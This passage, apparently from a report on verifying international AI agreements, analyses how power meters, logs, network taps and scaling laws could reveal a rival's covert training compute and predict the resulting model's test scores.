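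One day's recording contained hidden episodes of training lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, although an alarm was already active when 47 of them began. When an episode triggered a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. During those 28 minutes of inference there were no false alarms, though Kimpson calculates that the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour. The episodes also tested only one form of concealment.

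The weak point is the baseline, the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson distinguishes two ways it can go wrong. If the baseline lacks a declared activity, the monitor raises false alarms that nobody could overlook. Without idle time in its baseline, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. But if some training has contaminated the baseline, the monitor can miss hidden training and give no sign of a problem. An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, the recordings that set the threshold included idle time, but those that defined normal work did not. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

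The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't prove that a site is honest. Verifiers can test the monitor by running known training and checking that it raises an alarm. This test would have exposed the monitor with the mistaken baseline, which flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. It would not have exposed subtler corruption that left the monitor able to detect ordinary training but not hidden training. The safest remedy is for inspectors to witness the baseline recordings themselves on several days, because a monitor with a short baseline from one day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

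### A meter at the entrance to the site

Putting a probe on each of 100,000 chips would be a huge undertaking, and few owners would allow it. Kimpson and colleagues asked what a verifier could learn from one meter on a data centre's power supply. They had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated a data centre running a main job, either training or inference, alongside eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs.

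A search for a fixed beat works badly, because the beat of a real run wanders. One slow chip delays all the others, and changes in temperature alone can shift a run's speed by 1% or 2% over a day. The researchers borrowed a method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves. They cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measured how strongly the power fluctuated at each frequency. A program then looked for the best slowly changing path through the frames, scored as

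score = (total contrast along the path − total change in frequency) / number of frames

Contrast is the logarithm of the fluctuation at a given frequency relative to the frame's median. The second term counts steps of 0.0625 Hz, so the path can follow a drifting beat but is penalized for each jump. Random noise rarely produces a path that is both strong and smooth.

When the operator did not try to hide training, this method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detection rate of a simpler test for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 23% when the beat drifted moderately. A modest meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection dropped sharply to 33%, so the once-a-second utility readings that Chaudhary and colleagues used in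 their simulated grid would be too slow.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per five minutes still means about three false alarms a day at every innocent site. The researchers dealt with this by accumulating evidence. They gave each five-minute window a multiplier,

multiplier = 1 / (2√p)

where p is roughly the share of innocent windows that score at least as high. On an innocent site the multiplier averages one. A window so unusual that only 1% of innocent ones match it multiplies the evidence by five, and an ordinary window shrinks it. The alarm sounds when the running product passes 1,000, which five such unusual windows in succession would achieve. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, there were three false alarms.

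They then tried eight ways an operator might conceal a run. Most hardly affected the method. The strongest hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but by accumulating evidence the method still caught 87% of such runs within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 13%, the evidence didn't grow over time, so this test would never have flagged them, even if they had lasted months.

In an experiment with a very small language model, the strongest concealment strategy needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after the researchers retuned the training for it. If the 93% increase held for large models, the 90-day run on 100,000 chips in the earlier example would take about 174 days. A company might find that delay ruinous, but a government that wanted a secret model badly enough might accept it. The longer run would at least give other kinds of intelligence gathering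 more time to work.

### Lookalikes and smoother power

The main weakness of the facility meter is that the evidence for it is simulated. The training part of the simulation rests on published measurements, but the researchers devised the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real service. Real inference could be more regular than they assumed, for instance when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight. Sources other than training can also produce a regular power fluctuation. A single Nvidia A100 showed one at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz that came from its own power control. Dominion's cycle, at 0.40 Hz, is within that range, so its frequency alone would not be enough to identify the cause.

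Owners may also weaken the signal for legitimate engineering reasons. Grid operators dislike large rhythmic swings in power draw, and Cheerla reports that Southern Company, an American utility, now limits them to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. If training made the draw of a 130 MW site dip by 30%, the dip would be close to 40 MW, and the owner would have to smooth out much of it. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists software changes, power control on the chips and energy storage in the racks as ways to do this. An inspector with access to the site could put a meter between the chips and the smoothing equipment, but an observer out on the grid could not.

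### Power and the amount of computation

An agreement may allow training up to some compute threshold, in which case a verifier needs to know how many operations ran. At first sight a power meter should help, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how much help it really gives. They start from

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

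The energy used per operation is not fixed. On the A100 it varied by a factor of about 25, depending mainly on the numerical format and also on the values of the numbers. The owner controls both, along with the clock speed. The same total energy use can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

The researchers express the resulting doubt as a ratio, β:

β = hidden operations that the power record cannot rule out / operations the machine could perform in the same time

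β is the amount of hidden work a meter could not rule out, divided by the most work the machine could do in the number format its owner has declared. At β = 0 the meter would leave no room for hidden work, and at β = 1 the hidden work could equal everything the machine could do in that format. β can exceed 1 because hidden work could use 8-bit numbers, which an A100 handles twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers the researchers assumed for the declared work.

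Two limits determine the bound. One is energy: hidden work must fit within the verifier's uncertainty about what the declared work should have cost. The other is time, since a chip that is busy with declared work has less room for anything else. In symbols,

β = the smaller of [h × (r_high − r_low) + s] / r_hidden and (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity the declared work uses, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation might take. r_hidden is the lowest energy of a hidden operation, s is the uncertainty about overhead, and γ is the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one. The measured values, in trillionths of a joule, were 2.19 for r_high, 1.10 for r_low, 0.51 for r_hidden and about 0.13 for s. With γ = 2, both limits equal 1.16 at h = 0.42.

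The figure of 1.16 is a rather pessimistic worst case. It assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat at once, and the hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiment were multiplications of zeros, which compute nothing useful. To find out what a cheat could actually achieve, the researchers ran pairs of jobs that drew the same total energy, one honest and one with extra operations. The extra work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true worst case for a meter plus a check on the declared format lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

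The bound falls if the verifier knows more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it.

| What the verifier can rely on | β, worst case |
|---|---|
| Power meter and a check on the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Re-running of the declared work, with clock speed and memory use known | 0.34 |
| Hidden work no cheaper than the realistic AI computation the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| Overhead known to be that of a chip in use | 0.059 |

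The step from 1.16 to 0.34 requires knowing the clock speed, which verifiers have no trusted way to read today. Without it, re-running leaves β at about one. The last two rows depend on assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip that verifiers cannot confirm with the meter alone. If the verifier assumes only that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, as serious pretraining very probably would, the opening figure falls from 1.16 to 0.66.

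Even a ratio of 0.059 could mean a lot of computation at a large site. At their theoretical peak, 100,000 H100s could perform about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Nobody has shown that the ratio carries over from one A100 to such a site, but if it did, 5.9% would be 4.6 × 10^25 operations, more than the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The demonstrated ratio of 0.41 would correspond to 3.2 × 10^26 operations, about as much as the entire run in the earlier example.

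So power data can identify the type of work quite well but can only loosely bound the amount. Classification relies on a pattern in power use over time, and an operator who breaks that pattern makes training slower or less effective. Estimating the amount of work relies on total energy, but the energy used per operation can change without leaving a visible pattern in the record. A meter could therefore help to expose training at a site that had declared only inference, but it would provide weak evidence of whether a declared training run had stayed under a cap.

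### Schedules, logs and re-running

Records from inside the data centre can supply information that the power meter can't. The simplest is the cluster's schedule, which lists the jobs that ran, the chips they used and when they started and stopped. The owner writes the schedule and can falsify it. But if the owner hands it over in advance, inspectors can compare its claims, such as that a certain hall will serve customers all week, with the power record.

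Activity logs give more detailed evidence. The idea of using them to check rules on training goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In this design, protected software on each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model's weights held in that chip's memory. The owner separately keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips. For each saved copy, the owner must produce the transcript of the run it came from, and the two sides check together that repeating the training would lead to those weights. A copy without a matching transcript points to an undeclared run. The design also requires tracking the chips, since an owner could otherwise train on machines that inspectors don't know about.

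Shavit presented this design as a set of problems to solve, and several remain. Many existing chips lack the security features it needs, and owners may be unable to add them. The design also has to withstand government hackers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that on-chip methods could eventually have the smallest margins of error, but that both on-chip methods and external devices will probably remain possible to circumvent until research advances considerably.

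Re-running can also work without logs on the chips. The verifier picks parts of the declared work, repeats them on machines that both sides trust, and compares the results. A match is good evidence that the declared work took place, but it doesn't rule out other work. The verifier must therefore also check whether the declared jobs account for the site's whole capacity, using power measurements that give only uncertain estimates of the amount of computing. Exact repetition is also difficult because a model may give slightly different outputs when it runs on the same input again. A dishonest owner might also prepare code or data designed to pass a partial check.

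### Network taps

A network tap copies or records the traffic on a data line. Taps between the chips would give the most direct evidence of training, since they could capture the results that chips exchange. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every line between the data centre and the outside world. Their device computes a hash of all traffic on these lines, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, and the owner keeps the data.

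Later the verifier can choose some fingerprints and demand the matching data, which go to a protected facility for checking. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks will find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, a verifier has a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in a thousand. The number of checks does not grow with the volume of traffic, which makes the scheme plausible for very large sites. Passive splitters in the optical fibres let each side watch the device, so neither has to trust a processor that the other might have altered.

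The inventors have designed the device but not yet built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out through the monitored lines, but they would not stop the training itself. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on a portable drive, so the scheme also needs guards at the door.

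### Access to the site

Nearly all these methods need equipment on the rival's premises. The rival may agree to this, or an intelligence service may try to covertly place a sensor or take over an existing one, which is risky. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes only one of its six approaches, national intelligence work, as possibly feasible without the other side's cooperation.

The electricity supply is a partial exception. The sensors that recorded Dominion's data-centre cycle belong to the utility, and such sensors typically report 30 or 60 times a second. The simulated method needs only two readings a second, so a utility may already own a good enough meter. A foreign intelligence service would still have to obtain the data, and other customers on the same line could mask the signal. Chaudhary and colleagues' modest results with readings from shared substations suggest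 that the evidence may be much weaker when it is collected outside the site.

None of these methods measures what a model can do. A power record does not show whether the training data were good or whether the model learned anything. Kimpson included a run that discarded every weight update and so could not improve the model, and his monitor flagged it as reliably as real training. Shavit's logs come closest because they link a chip's activity to particular weights, so inspectors could test the finished model if its owner let them.

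## Scaling experiments that predict test scores from training compute

Even if inspectors know a rival's training compute exactly, how well they can judge the model's ability from it depends on what else they know. Compute predicts ability best when one developer trains a series of models from small to large and changes only the scale, keeping the design, mix of data and training method the same. Developers do this with inexpensive trial models before large runs to avoid spending a lot of money on a large model that disappoints. Their results show how well compute can predict ability under the best conditions.

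### Loss and the power law

Developers can predict a model's loss more accurately than any other quantity. Loss measures how badly the model guesses the next token in text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. The model's overall loss is the average over all tokens in the text.

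Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that loss falls along a regular curve, a power law, as developers increase model size, data or compute. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the version for model size as

L(N) ≈ (N_c / N)^α + L_∞

Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters. Researchers fit the constants N_c and α to their trial models. N_c sets the scale, and α sets how quickly loss falls as models grow. L_∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, because no model can predict text perfectly.

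In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues put model size and data into one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the floor, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Since C ≈ 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed compute budget must train a larger model on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that loss for a given compute budget was lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example would train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 32 trillion tokens. Developers often use more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had nearly 40.

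If the developer keeps the ratio constant, loss depends on compute alone. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase removes about a fifth of what is left.

Such forecasts can be very accurate. The Marin project, which develops models in the open, trained a series called Delphi with budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. According to the description of one model in the series, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team registered its forecast for the largest run in advance. The forecast used 300 times less compute than that run and came within 0.2% of its final loss.

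A scaling law's fitted constants apply only to the training recipe that produced them. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* warns that the exponents are not universal, and that even the power-law shape may partly reflect how researchers fit their curves. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* used 485 published models to fit more than 1,000 scaling laws. Its estimates were generally most accurate when they came from models close in size to the one being predicted. Otherwise identical runs also varied enough by chance that several small trial models were sometimes more useful than a single large one.

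### From loss to correct answers

A government may want to know whether a rival's model can find flaws in software, but it cannot tell this directly from the model's loss. One reason is all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady improvement look like almost no progress followed by a sudden jump. Suppose a problem has ten steps, any mistake spoils the answer, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The model then solves the problem with probability p^10, which is about 0.1% at p = 0.5, 3% at 0.7, 35% at 0.9 and 60% at 0.95.

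Guessing also hides early progress. On a test with four choices per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing, so a small real gain is hard to tell from luck.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that small models lacked and large ones had, a pattern known as emergence. The following year Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. A more gradual score, such as the probability a model gives the right answer, may improve steadily over the same range. When Marin's models are trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP, their accuracy stays near chance, but these probabilities already improve smoothly. The Marin team therefore predicts a gradual score first, then converts it into accuracy with a curve fitted to other developers' models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho,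 2025) points out, however, that changing the score doesn't remove every jump.

A sudden jump in test scores matters to a verifier even if all-or-nothing scoring fully explains it. An attack program with one fatal error does not work, so all-or-nothing scoring is often the right measure of danger. Scores that give partial credit can provide early warning of a jump, but they usually require the model's internal probabilities, which its owner does not have to share.

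### Can developers forecast test scores?

Two papers from 2025 reached apparently opposite conclusions about forecasting test scores. In July, Lourie and colleagues re-examined results for 46 tasks from an earlier set of experiments to see whether each task's score followed a straight line when plotted against a suitably transformed loss, which would make it easy to extrapolate. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, did. On the other 28, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much or showed no trend.

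They also found that the choice of text for measuring loss could change which training data looked better. They compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, both groups of models followed the same curve relating loss to score when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, C4 appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4 but worse when they measured it on code.

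The experimental set-up also mattered. Ten tasks appeared in two studies, and the researchers showed three whose trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as model design and the number of answers offered. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study, but only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

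In December a team at Apple published a more optimistic result. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, in 130 experiments. They skipped loss altogether and related test scores directly to compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, C is training compute in FLOP, and A and α are constants for each test. The formula gives an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, climbs and levels off towards 100%. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled the score so that random guessing would score zero.

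They fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times as large. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points across 12 tests, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A version that treats model size and data separately, like Hoffmann's formula, was off by 1.8 points on a different set of held-out runs.

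Krajewski and colleagues also tried the older two-step method, which predicts a gradual measure from compute and then the test score from that measure. Its errors were roughly three times as large, because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second. The two-step curves often fit the smaller models better, so a close fit to past runs does not guarantee a good forecast.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used one design and one training method, chose 12 popular tests and fitted the law only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, which excludes most of the range where scores look flat or erratic. Lourie and colleagues used a much broader set of tasks and compared models across training collections and research groups. They also counted sudden S-shaped improvement as irregular, whereas Krajewski's formula can accommodate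 some of it. They related scores to loss, while Krajewski and colleagues related them to compute.

Both teams say that a scaling law is valid only in its own setting. Krajewski and colleagues list conditions for theirs, including a fixed mix of data and enough compute to raise scores clearly above chance. They did not test mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the model processes each token, and they warn that later training can change the scores. So a developer who controls the training recipe and checks each test can often forecast well, but the 39% figure is a reason not to assume this will work for an arbitrary task or somebody else's model.

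### Equal loss, unequal skills

Models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same design and the same data sources, but mixed the sources in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The researchers also compared published models from several developers and found that those with the same loss could have quite different scores on BBH and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

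Loss is an average in which every token counts equally, so two models can have the same loss even if one is better at predicting computer code and the other at predicting news. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) note in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that a clean overall trend can likewise hide unequal progress on different kinds of test text. They trained 255 models with matched compute budgets to follow how such gaps change with scale.

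Ge and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular skill. Using 550 sample texts, they predicted test scores with a mean squared error of around 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a typical error of about three percentage points. But the method requires the model's loss on each token, so an outsider must have the weights or an interface that reveals token probabilities.

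Test scores also depend on how much help the prompt contains. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, tested 12 versions of Meta's Llama 2 on 65,500 problems in arithmetic, common sense and translation. They put up to 511 worked examples in front of each problem. With some constants merged, their formula is

score = [1 − exp(−a × C^α)] × [1 − exp(−b × n^β)] × penalty

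where n is the length of the prompt in tokens, and a, b, α and β are fitted constants. The penalty sharply reduces the score when the prompt is longer than the model can handle. Because the terms multiply, extra examples help little if the model had too little training to use them, and extra training helps less if the prompt is bare. The average error was 1.0 point in arithmetic, 3.7 in common sense and 0.7 in translation. A forecast from compute alone would give one score for every prompt length and miss these differences.

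A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a problem on one try in twenty, and the tries are independent, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in twenty tries. Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to repeated attempts at programming problems and predicted the held-out results with an average error of 2.8 points.

### A worked forecast

GSM8K shows how a forecast from compute works in practice. The columns in Apple's published table of coefficients seem to be mislabelled, since taken literally they would give every model a score of 100%. They make sense if the first column is e^(−α) and the second is ln A. The law for GSM8K is then

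score = exp(−e^18.63 / C^0.3727)

For a run of 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, the largest in the study, C^0.3727 is about 2.6 × 10^8 and e^18.63 is about 1.23 × 10^8. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.475, and exp(−0.475) is 0.62, or 62%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted GSM8K score | Position in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16% | Well within the trial runs |
| 6 × 10^21 | 39% | Upper limit of the runs fitted in the forecasting test |
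| 3.8 × 10^22 | 62% | Largest run in the study |
| 3.8 × 10^23 | 82% | Ten times beyond the largest run |

These coefficients come from a fit to all the runs. The average error of 5.6 points comes from a separate fit that left out the larger runs. Applying that error to the prediction of 62% gives a rough range of 56% to 68%, though some individual errors may well be larger than the average.

At ten times the compute covered by the data, the law predicts a score of 82%, but the study gives no error band for that range. A simple calculation illustrates how the error might grow. If the score at 6 × 10^21 FLOP stays at 39% but the score at 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP is 5.6 points lower or higher than predicted, extending the curve by another factor of ten gives 74% or 88%. Even this range assumes that the formula still holds, which the study did not test.

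The law predicts a score of about 98% at 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the compute used in the earlier example. At that level, the test can barely distinguish a good model from a much better one. A verifier concerned about the largest runs needs a harder test, but the small trial models all score near zero on a test that is hard enough.

### When the small models score zero

If all the trial models score near zero, many different curves fit the results equally well, so predictions for larger models can be far off. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary curve to the scores of the two smallest models in the published Qwen2.5 family and used it to predict how a model with 32 billion parameters would score on competition mathematics. The curve predicted almost 100%, but the model scored 12%.

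Their solution is to make the test easier by degrees. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each token of the answer. A number H measures the amount of help and is zero for the original test. With enough help even weak models solve some problems, and their scores rise smoothly with both help and scale. The researchers fit a single formula to all these scores:

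score = the larger of F and [low + (high − low) × σ(a × log C + b × H + d)]

F is the score of models too weak to make progress. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, "low" and "high" are the score's lower and upper limits, and a, b and d are fitted constants. In this formula, more help has the same effect as more compute, so the small models' scores with help show the shape of the curve. Setting H to zero then gives the forecast for a large model without help.

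The largest Delphi model, trained with 10^23 FLOP, scored 25.9% on GSM8K. An ordinary curve fitted to models of up to 10^20 FLOP predicted a score 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. With help from a stronger model in the tests, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the score to within three points using only the runs of up to 10^20 FLOP, each of which used at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute.

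That accuracy depended on training extra models from different random starting points and averaging the results at each compute budget. Over nine forecasts based on different sets of trial models, the average error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when the researchers used only the original run at each budget.

The tests covered mathematics and exam questions with known solutions. The researchers suggest extending the method to long tasks and safety tests but have not yet tried this, so it is unclear whether a developer could use the method to predict a dangerous skill such as hacking.

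### What an outsider lacks

A foreign observer normally has neither the developer's training recipe nor its data, and a scaling law fitted to one recipe can fail badly on another. Apple's law for GSM8K predicts a score of 72% at 10^23 FLOP, but the Delphi model trained with that much compute scored 25.9%. The law also predicts 16% at 10^21 FLOP, well inside the range of Apple's experiments, where the Delphi models scored 2% at most, so the gap isn't only due to extrapolating beyond Apple's largest run.

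Differences in how the two groups ran the test may explain part of the gap, but the training data probably explain more. The Apple team took 10% of its training tokens from a collection of mathematical reasoning. Models it trained only on general web text, with budgets of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, did no better than chance at mathematics and programming. At the top of that range, a model could therefore score 39% on GSM8K or almost zero with the same compute, depending on its training data.

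A perfect count of chips and hours would remove errors in the compute estimate, but those errors matter much less than not knowing the training recipe. If the observer's compute estimate for Apple's largest run were half or twice the true figure, the prediction would move from 62% to 54% or 69%.

Some forecasts across developers are more accurate. Montgomery and colleagues applied their law, based on small and medium versions of Llama 2, to the largest version and to four models from Google and Alibaba. The average error across the three kinds of task was 1.9 points for the largest Llama 2 and 6.8 points for the other developers' models. For one of those models, the law's prediction on common sense was 26 points too low. The law was more accurate within the Llama 2 family, as expected, but one model is weak evidence. An observer also could not have known in advance which of the other developers'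 models would have such a large error.

The developer's small trial models show how its particular recipe behaves. *DataDecide* (2025) describes experiments with 25 collections of training text. Rankings based on models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections would produce the better billion-parameter model in about 80% of comparisons. A developer can run such experiments on data it is considering, but a rival rarely knows which data those are. A rich government could train its own series of models as a stand-in, but the resulting curve would describe the government's recipe rather than the developer's.

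Outsiders can forecast a model's scores more accurately if the rival has published smaller models from the same family. Van Adrichem and colleagues used such families from Google and Alibaba to forecast the larger members. Across these and Delphi, their median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a program that learned from published models how scores develop during training. It predicted scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, and it also worked on families absent from its training data. But it needs the model's own earlier scores and its loss on individual tokens, which a secret programme would not release. A developer may also change its training methods between the small models it publishes and the large one it doesn't. Efficiency gains, later training and distillation can all raise ability in ways that a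 curve fitted to earlier models does not capture.

The developer's own forecast and the trial results behind it already account for the recipe and the data. For judging what a model can do, a leaked table of those results could be more useful to an intelligence service than a better count of the rival's chips.

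## Why models trained with equal compute differ in ability

An observer who can't see a rival's trial runs can still look at what other developers have achieved with similar compute. Thousands of models have public test scores, and analysts can estimate the training compute of many of them from their parameter and token counts. The models differ in design, data and training methods, so the comparison is messier than a controlled scaling experiment but closer to the observer's situation.

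### The best score for a given amount of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 models with published scores and tested another 2,400 open-weight models themselves. They wanted to know what score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. For each of six tests they fitted a curve that lies above about 98% of the models:

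ceiling = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

C is the compute used to pretrain the base model, σ is again an S-shaped function, and the other quantities are fitted constants. The fitting procedure multiplies each model's distance from the curve by 0.98 if the model scores above it and by 0.02 if it scores below. It then chooses the curve with the smallest total, which therefore runs close to the top of the scores.

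One outlier could easily distort a curve drawn through the best model at each level of compute. Among variants of the small model Llama 3.2 1B, one with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on the reasoning test BBH, while the next best scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that such isolated results can come from leaked test questions or from training aimed at the test.

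| Test | Subject | Ceiling at 10^24 FLOP | Stable over time? | Gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Mostly, after an early rise | Large |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning | 70% | Yes | Small |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% | Yes | Small |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | No, it kept rising | Large |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% | Yes | Small |
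| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes | Small |

To check whether the curves hold over time, the researchers sorted the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted each curve on one period and tested it on the next. If a curve still holds, about 2% of the newer models should lie above it. On four tests the actual share was within two percentage points of that, but in mathematics too many newer models were above the curve. The 2,400 additional models, some as recent as March 2026, also mostly stayed below the old curves, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics.

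Many models score well below the ceiling for their compute. Each model below the ceiling adds 0.02 times its shortfall to the fitting error, so the published average error of 0.00408 implies an average shortfall of at most about 20 percentage points. The same calculation gives 27 points for a flat ceiling that ignores compute, so knowing a model's compute narrows the range of likely scores only modestly. However, many of these models are variants that outsiders made from a few popular base models, and a well-funded state programme would probably come closer to the ceiling.

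### How much of the difference compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at the whole range of scores. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation to their MMLU-Pro results:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the left side, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. The period term represents progress that all developers share, and the developer term represents a company's lasting advantage. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% was in the remainder, which differs from model to model even within one company.

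Mertens and colleagues also estimate that, among models from the ten main developers, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after allowing for developer and date. For two models trained with equal compute, that gap is roughly the difference between scoring 65% and 35%.

The study found a much stronger link at the frontier, where it attributes 80% to 90% of performance to compute. This is consistent with the 32% figure because compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the top model of the first period (Llama 2 70B) and the top model of the last (GPT-4.5), which outweighs a 41-fold difference in efficiency. But the frontier result rests on very few models, and the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate. The effect of compute was also weaker among the larger models of the main developers, at 0.47 instead of 0.79. At 0.47, compute would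 account for about 70% of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 and would still be the largest single cause.

### Better methods and data

Developers learn from one another's published work, and Mertens and colleagues estimate that this shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute between early 2023 and late 2024. Efficiency also varies by company. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers. DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient, the lowest figure among the ten main developers, which is surprising because the company's low costs had startled American officials. The sample excludes reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

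Chip counts and power draw don't reveal these efficiency gains, because a better training method can run on the same machines at the same power, or on fewer machines. At the ratio of 41, an efficient model trained on 2,400 H100s could match an inefficient one trained for the same time on 100,000. A site with 2,400 H100s would draw only about 3 MW, and satellite searches work poorly for sites that small. The ratio may well be smaller for the largest models, since the study's biggest efficiency differences were among small ones.

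Some apparent gains in efficiency depend on compute used to train another model. The compute needed for a main developer to reach a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period, from a Google model to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. The compute figure for Minitron seems to cover only that last stage.

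### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

Post-training changes some scores far more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that models that had only been pretrained were already near the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but well below it in mathematics and instruction-following. They also estimated that the ceiling for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, and from 3% to 94% in mathematics, between the earliest and latest models in their data.

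Post-training doesn't explain all of that, because newer small models were usually also pretrained on more text. Even so, training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the table gives a mathematics ceiling of 54%. The gap between 54% and 94% is probably because most of the models behind the lower figure are older. A government that relied on last year's curve could badly underestimate a rival's new model.

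Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training most closely tied to recent gains in mathematics and programming. The model attempts many problems, and training rewards the successful attempts. Neither study isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses chips and electricity, but the amount can be small. If post-training took 2% as much compute as pretraining, as in the example from Erben and colleagues, it would occupy the 100,000 chips of the earlier example for less than two days.

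Even a long round of reinforcement learning may be hard to recognise. The model spends much of the time generating attempts, which is inference, and the developer can spread that work over separate groups of chips. A site's power record might then look like that of a site serving customers, with occasional bursts of training, and lack the regular pattern that a meter can detect in pretraining.

### Distillation from a stronger model

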